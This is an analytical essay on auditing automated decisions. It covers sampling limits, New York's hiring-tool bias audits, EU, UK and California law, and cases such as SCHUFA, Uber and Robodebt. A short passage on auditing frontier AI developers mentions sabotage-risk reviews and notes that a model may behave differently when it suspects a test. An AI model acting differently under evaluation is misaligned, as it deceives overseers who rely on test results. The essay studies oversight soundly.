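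If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. A lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year could still get almost 1,000 of them wrong. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If a fault affects 1 applicant in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including anyone affected. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 decisions and find no errors.

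The limit applies only to applicants as a whole. If 6 of the 300 belong to a small minority and the auditor finds no faults in those 6 decisions, the fault rate for that minority could still be as high as 39 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who spots only half of them can conclude only that the true rate is below about 2 per cent.

Faults in the criteria don't show up. An auditor who checks whether each score follows from the recorded figures will find no error in the case of the applicant whose file still lists a repaid loan. An auditor who accepts the pass mark of 30 as given will also find no error when it excludes good borrowers. Discrimination may become visible only when someone compares groups of files.

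Auditors need a random sample drawn from a complete list of decisions, and the lender's own log might be incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system behaves. A random sample of real decisions supports a conclusion about similar decisions in the same period. Applications invented by the auditor can help find particular faults, but even a thousand of them don't support that conclusion. Neither method covers a model the lender installs later.

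### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

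The audit must report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although the employer may be violating laws against discrimination.

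Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide unequal chances of getting an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and they are nine men and one woman, women's interview rate is 0.11 times men's.

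### Why so few audits appeared

Wright and co-authors searched employers' websites for the audits and notices. They found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the small number doesn't prove that they were breaking it. Wright and co-authors call this situation "null compliance".

The definition gives employers discretion over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, it applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal would have covered most such tools. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several can now conclude that it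 needs no audit. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, though, biased recommendations swayed people who were free to ignore them.

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may not be covered by the law. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list and employers posted their audits in different places. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Job applicants are unlikely to do this much work before deciding where to apply.

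### What the published audits contain

Most individual results looked good. In the reports that Wright and co-authors collected, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. But one audit contains many ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. Employers with worse results may also have been less willing to publish, or more inclined to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

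Missing data makes even these figures doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, but another 60 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 out of 160 and the ratio would be 0.56. If all 60 were women and the tool advanced them, women's selection rate would be 105 out of 160, which is higher than men's.

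Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Under either assumption, readers can't tell from the published ratio alone whether a group fared badly.

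The law also lets auditors use data that has little to do with the employer. They can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted. If there isn't enough historical data, auditors can use test data, as they did in 16 per cent of the reports. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits didn't measure how the tool scores real applicants.

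Companies still made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Critics of auditing warn about this kind of false comfort, and some of these examples came from companies that followed the city's rules.

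### What the auditors say

Groves and co-authors interviewed firms that conduct these audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews, auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors pick favourable results. Groves and co-authors also analysed comments on the draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools and helped exclude other characteristics, such as disability, age and pregnancy.

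Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work at an audit firm, describe similar problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They built software to automate the required tests and had trouble with data reliability, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself. Their firm sells broader audits than the law requires, so it has an interest in calling the legal minimum inadequate, but Gerchick and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from the published documents.

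Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled what a competent audit involves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave it to the auditor, or to some future standard, how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool. Auditors elsewhere face similar problems. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data, disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which measure of fairness to use. It adds that the law doesn't always require auditors to disclose their reports, which limits public knowledge about auditing standards.

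Better software would solve only some of this. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), which draws on interviews with practitioners, calls for investment in new tools as well as shared infrastructure, standards for communicating results, and advocacy for particular policies. It argues that an audit study does not guarantee accountability. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes algorithmic auditing as a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital.

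### Enforcement in New York, and a different approach in the UK

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools and that 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

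Relying on complaints was a weakness from the start, because an applicant can complain about a missing notice only if she suspects that the employer used a tool, and she is most likely to learn that from the notice. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The law was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) told employers that its enforcement had significant gaps. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local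 Law 25 of 2026*. Tougher enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it can't make the impact ratio more informative or extend the law to employers that the definition leaves out.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited recruitment tools in 2024. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the office's general framework for auditing AI, under which auditors examine an organisation's procedures, processes, records and activities. Such an audit can cover much more than a table of ratios, including how a company obtained applicants' data and whether it needed all of it, and the company can't choose a lenient auditor. But a regulator's staff can visit only so many companies, whereas New York's law makes each employer arrange its own audit. A city could combine the two approaches by requiring every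 employer to arrange an audit and having its own inspectors repeat a random sample.

### Auditing the developers of frontier AI

A lender that rents a language model depends on tests that only the model's developer can arrange. Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of companies that develop frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify the companies' safety and security claims and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice.

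Nobody was carrying out full independent audits by December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing and scope of the tests and the publication of the results. Evaluations were usually one-off, although companies kept changing their systems. Even so, government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems before release, and the developers fixed them. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

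The levels differ in how much an auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

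A model that suspects a test may behave differently from usual, which makes its behaviour in tests a weaker guide to its ordinary behaviour.

To deal with constant changes, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the assumptions behind it and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. This would be sensible for lenders too. An eleven-month-old bias audit satisfies New York's law even if the vendor has since replaced the model.

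There is more disagreement about who should do the auditing. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI and because governments struggle to hire enough experts. A public-interest body with government-approved standards would accredit the auditors and could remove them. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, which would have more work under this plan. If developers pay their auditors directly, the plan also creates the conflict of interest that the paper warns about, so much depends on the supervising body and on finding another way to fund the audits.

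The proposal covers only some of the threats to people's autonomy. It includes emotional dependence on AI systems but not the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI. It also doesn't deal with companies that only use someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A lender using a rented model would therefore need its own audit of how it treats applicants, and its auditor would have to rely on another auditor's verdict about the model.

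## What the law requires and how courts and regulators have applied it

An auditor can demand a lender's records, and a refused applicant can demand an answer, only if the law gives them that power. The main rules in the EU, the UK and California cover different decisions, and some have not taken effect yet.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data | No significant decision by software alone, with three exceptions | 25 May 2018 |
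| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Mainly the makers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs, and a design that lets people oversee the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | An explanation of a harmful decision | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is doubtful |
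| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Organisations that let software make significant decisions alone | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | 5 February 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | Employers | A human check before discipline or dismissal that rests mainly on software | 1 July 2027 |

### When software decides alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 22, people can generally refuse to have software alone make a decision about them, with or without profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or matters to them about as much. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. Profiling means using someone's data to assess or predict things about them, such as whether they will repay a loan.

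According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, software may decide alone only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorises it. A lender that relies on consent or a contract must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

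Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the loan applicant's rights under it depend on what the officer did in the minute spent on her file, which she has no way of knowing. If that minute counts as human involvement, she can't use Article 22 to contest the refusal. If the officer only clicked through, the lender needs one of the three exceptions and owes her the safeguards.

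### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, points out that these include systems that judge people's creditworthiness. The Act may not cover the simplest scoring models, such as a points table that a lender's staff drew up by hand, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote themselves.

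Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the article lists the minimum contents of a log, including who verified each match. It has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender could argue that its log complies even if it doesn't record whether the officer opened the file. Article 12 also doesn't require a second writer. Other articles set a minimum of six months for keeping logs. That is too short for an applicant who discovers a mistake a year later, although banking rules may require a lender to keep them longer.

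Article 14, *Human oversight*, requires systems to be designed so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides this work. The provider, the company that makes the system, has the duty to make awareness possible, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. The provider of a scoring model can display a warning, but it can't change a lender's quota that leaves an officer two minutes for each file. The Act does require the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

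Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers people whom Article 22 leaves out, because it applies even when software didn't make the decision alone. The loan applicant could use it even if the officer reviewed her file carefully. The refusal would have to affect her significantly, and she would have to believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender would then have to give her a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

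BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation, argues that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. *Article 86* doesn't include a right to have the decision changed. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. The last paragraph of *Article 86* limits the right to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

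### Postponed duties and an exemption for old systems

The EU planned to apply most of these rules from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (EUR-Lex) postponed the duties in Articles 12 and 14 without changing their wording. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and so applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, reproducing the consolidated Act).

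It is unclear what use anyone can make of Article 86 before December 2027, and no court has settled the question. The right applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender that receives a request now could argue that no system has that status yet. The applicant could respond that lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 and that the Act already lists the high-risk uses.

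The amended Act also exempts many systems already in use. If a lender's model is on the market or in service before the duties begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. A lender could run an old model for years without meeting the new requirements, though it isn't clear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

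Another amendment concerns the sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that auditors need to test for discrimination. Under the new Article 4a, providers may process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. A lender that uses someone else's system may also process it under the same safeguards. One condition is that other parties may not receive or access the data, which protects applicants' privacy but could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the lender's test.

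### The UK's and California's versions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Under the current chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, software may make significant decisions alone, but stricter conditions apply if those decisions are based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When software decides alone, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

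A British lender no longer has to show that it needed to automate its refusals, but it must have a procedure for people who object. This places more of the burden on the applicant, who has to notice a problem and object. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, Article 22C is a contestation standard rather than a rule, because it doesn't specify how quickly the lender must respond or what the reviewer must examine. Ministers can add such details with Parliament's approval.

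California's SB 947 covers workers, not borrowers, so it would protect the loan officer if the lender's software rated officers by speed and recommended dismissing the slowest. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on software, it must have a person corroborate the result. It may not use a result that this person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

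The worker must also receive a plain written notice with contact details for someone who can answer questions, and she can ask for a description of her own data that the software used. Once it is clear in a legal proceeding that the employer used such software, the employer must prove that it either followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the software. This helps workers because the employer holds the records.

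The corroboration rule lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the software's result. If the data are wrong, the reviewer can confirm the mistake in good faith. A requirement to consult at least one other source would have prevented this.

Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. The February version gave workers a right to sue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). The final law instead leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. In June the bill still covered the deactivation of workers' accounts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The final prohibition covers only disciplinary and termination decisions, so it may do little for drivers who work through an app.

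### A score that is already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, sells scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the bureau to explain the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

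The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The bureau knew how it had calculated the score but said it had no duty to explain it, while the lender had made the final decision but didn't know the calculation. If the law had covered only the lender, no one would have had to give the applicant a useful explanation. The court relied on this gap in protection when it interpreted "decision" broadly.

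The judgment makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting a decision between two companies. But the court did not say how much a company must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". If a bank approves a tenth of applicants with failing scores, its lawyers will argue that it only consults the score. The court sent the woman's case back to the German court, which had to decide whether a German statute permitted the scoring.

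### What the company has to explain

The Austrian case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, indicated that she might not pay. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR requires in such cases. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then declined to act, saying the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision too, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

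The court held that a company must explain to the person the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The court suggested that a company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

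For the refused loan, it would mean telling the applicant that she would have passed with 1,500 less debt. The words "actually applied" also rule out a general leaflet about credit scoring, but they don't stop the lender from choosing the most convenient of several true counterfactuals.

Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that thinks the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The failure was again a lack of explanation, but review was also slow, since the customer had already won and still had to go back to court to find out what she was entitled to.

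### Uber's blocked drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software had temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions.

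*Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". On this account, the main failure was that no human oversaw the decisions, and drivers found it harder to object because they lacked information.

Uber denies much of this and has appealed. According to Toby Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

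That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, while the case concerns incidents from 2018 to 2022 and includes temporary suspensions. The authority also based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, not on an amount per driver, so dividing it by 126 to get about €6.5 million per driver means little.

Whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations is a question of fact. A complete record of who opened each driver's file, and when, would largely answer it, if someone other than Uber could vouch for the record. The appeal court would still have to decide whether what those people did amounted to a review.

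The remedy came late, since the French regulator had received the complaint in 2020 from a human rights association acting for 171 drivers. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for providing poor information and €290 million for sending data outside the EU. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations, which should help current drivers. The fine does not compensate drivers who lost work, but a Swiss digital-rights group told Sterling that it was preparing a class action for them.

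### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much they had raised their pupils' test results, and it used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In 2017 federal judge Stephen Smith let one part of their case go to trial, holding that a jury could find the district had violated due process because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

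The vendor, SAS, kept its source code and other information secret even from the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to do so, and that teachers who tried to reproduce their own scores with the information available to them would fail. SAS presumably had records, but nobody outside the company could use them to review the scores, so the district's managers could only pass on numbers they could not verify.

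But the judge rejected the claim that the ratings were too inaccurate to be lawful, because American constitutional law lets public bodies use quite crude methods as long as they have some rational basis. Teachers therefore had a much better chance of challenging a score because they couldn't check it than because it was inaccurate. Even objections to secrecy don't always succeed. A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider secret risk scores within limits.

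The parties settled later in 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them, while SAS could keep its methods secret. This seems a sensible way to treat secrecy in public decisions, because it lets the institution choose between keeping the scoring secret and having the power to dismiss people based on it. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether any particular teacher's score was wrong.

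### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian scheme, described earlier, that spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights to find overpaid benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

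A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Ministers and officials had gone ahead with it even though government lawyers had advised beforehand that averaging didn't fit the law on benefits.

Several safeguards then failed. Compliance officers had previously investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for details. The scheme dropped most of this work and left people to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips from years before. The department did not make clear in its letters how it had calculated the debt or that averaging might produce a false one.

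Review helped some individuals but did not protect the wider public. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so officials could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. The national ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the Commission found that officials had misled that inquiry, which is easy to do when an independent reviewer depends on the audited party for documents.

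The scheme's rule was unlawful, and better logs would not have fixed that. The software applied the same rule to everyone, and a cryptographic proof of procedural regularity would have confirmed that it did. Checking the output against the rule would therefore not have exposed the problem. An auditor would have had to compare the rule with the legislation.

The Commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, plain-language explanations, access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms, and a public body to monitor and audit such decisions. These measures address the failures it found, though the proposed body would need powers that the ombudsman did not use effectively. The government repaid the money it collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

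### When a person's involvement counts

The Dutch authority found that there was no human review, so it didn't have to decide how good one must be. The refused loan is a harder case because the officer did open the file, at 10:05, but accepted the score at 10:06. No statute establishes whether a review that short is enough.

Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK has put this idea into statute. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance from the British regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The statute requires only that anyone assessing this consider, among other things,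 how far the decision came from profiling. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for British local government, adds that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

Courts can apply these tests to the same facts and reach different conclusions. In an earlier dispute, drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud took the company to court in Amsterdam. Uber replied that specialist employees had investigated them and that two had to agree before it permanently blocked an account. The district court accepted this in 2021, but two years later the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not established their qualifications and knowledge.

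The test in SCHUFA is instead how strongly the outcome depends on the score. This is easier to measure than a reviewer's state of mind, but it can mislead. The two lenders compared earlier, which had the same override rate, both seem to draw strongly on their software, but officers at only one of them caught most of the software's errors.

A test based only on conduct has the opposite weakness, because officers can read each file for ten minutes and still miss most mistakes, as the experiments on oversight suggest. For a single refusal, it would be reasonable to ask whether the officer had the relevant facts, enough time, and the freedom to disagree without penalty. For the lender's whole procedure, a regulator should also ask for evidence that officers catch errors, for example by testing them with planted mistakes. None of the laws discussed here expressly requires that evidence.

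The European and British rules also give lenders an incentive to add a poor human review that merely looks good. A meaningful review takes a lender's decisions outside Article 22 or Article 22C, and applicants then lose the specific right to contest them. That may be a fair exchange if the review is good, but an applicant has little chance of proving that it isn't. Article 86 of the AI Act and California's rule on decisions that rest "primarily" on software avoid part of this problem, since their protections still apply when a person takes part. UK ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful, which could make the test stricter or easier to satisfy.

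The next evidence may come from recruitment, the subject of a joint action that the European Data Protection Board plans for 2027, in which national authorities carry out parallel examinations. If they observe how recruiters handle automated rankings, rather than only collecting policies, they could find out how reviewers use the time and information they have. Employers would also learn what several regulators consider a sufficient review.

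### Failures that never reach a court

Legal cases establish what happened to particular people better than almost any other kind of evidence, because witnesses testify and courts can order disclosure. But they can't show how common such failures are. The Austrian customer went to court repeatedly over a contract worth €10 a month, which few people would do. Uber's drivers had an association to file their complaint, and Houston's teachers had a union.

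Court cases can't establish whether automated decisions go wrong more often than those of unaided officials. Suppose one lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people but gives each of them accurate reasons, and 5 of them sue. Another wrongly refuses 5,000 people and tells them nothing, and none of them sue. Counting cases would make the first lender look worse. Systems that work well don't appear in law reports either.

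The outcomes are also less final than they look. Settlements leave the main question open, and courts often reduce or overturn large GDPR fines on appeal, as Sterling notes. The software may also have changed by the time of a ruling. The Uber decision came four years after the last incidents it covers, and the appeal court will be ruling on a system that the company no longer runs in that form.
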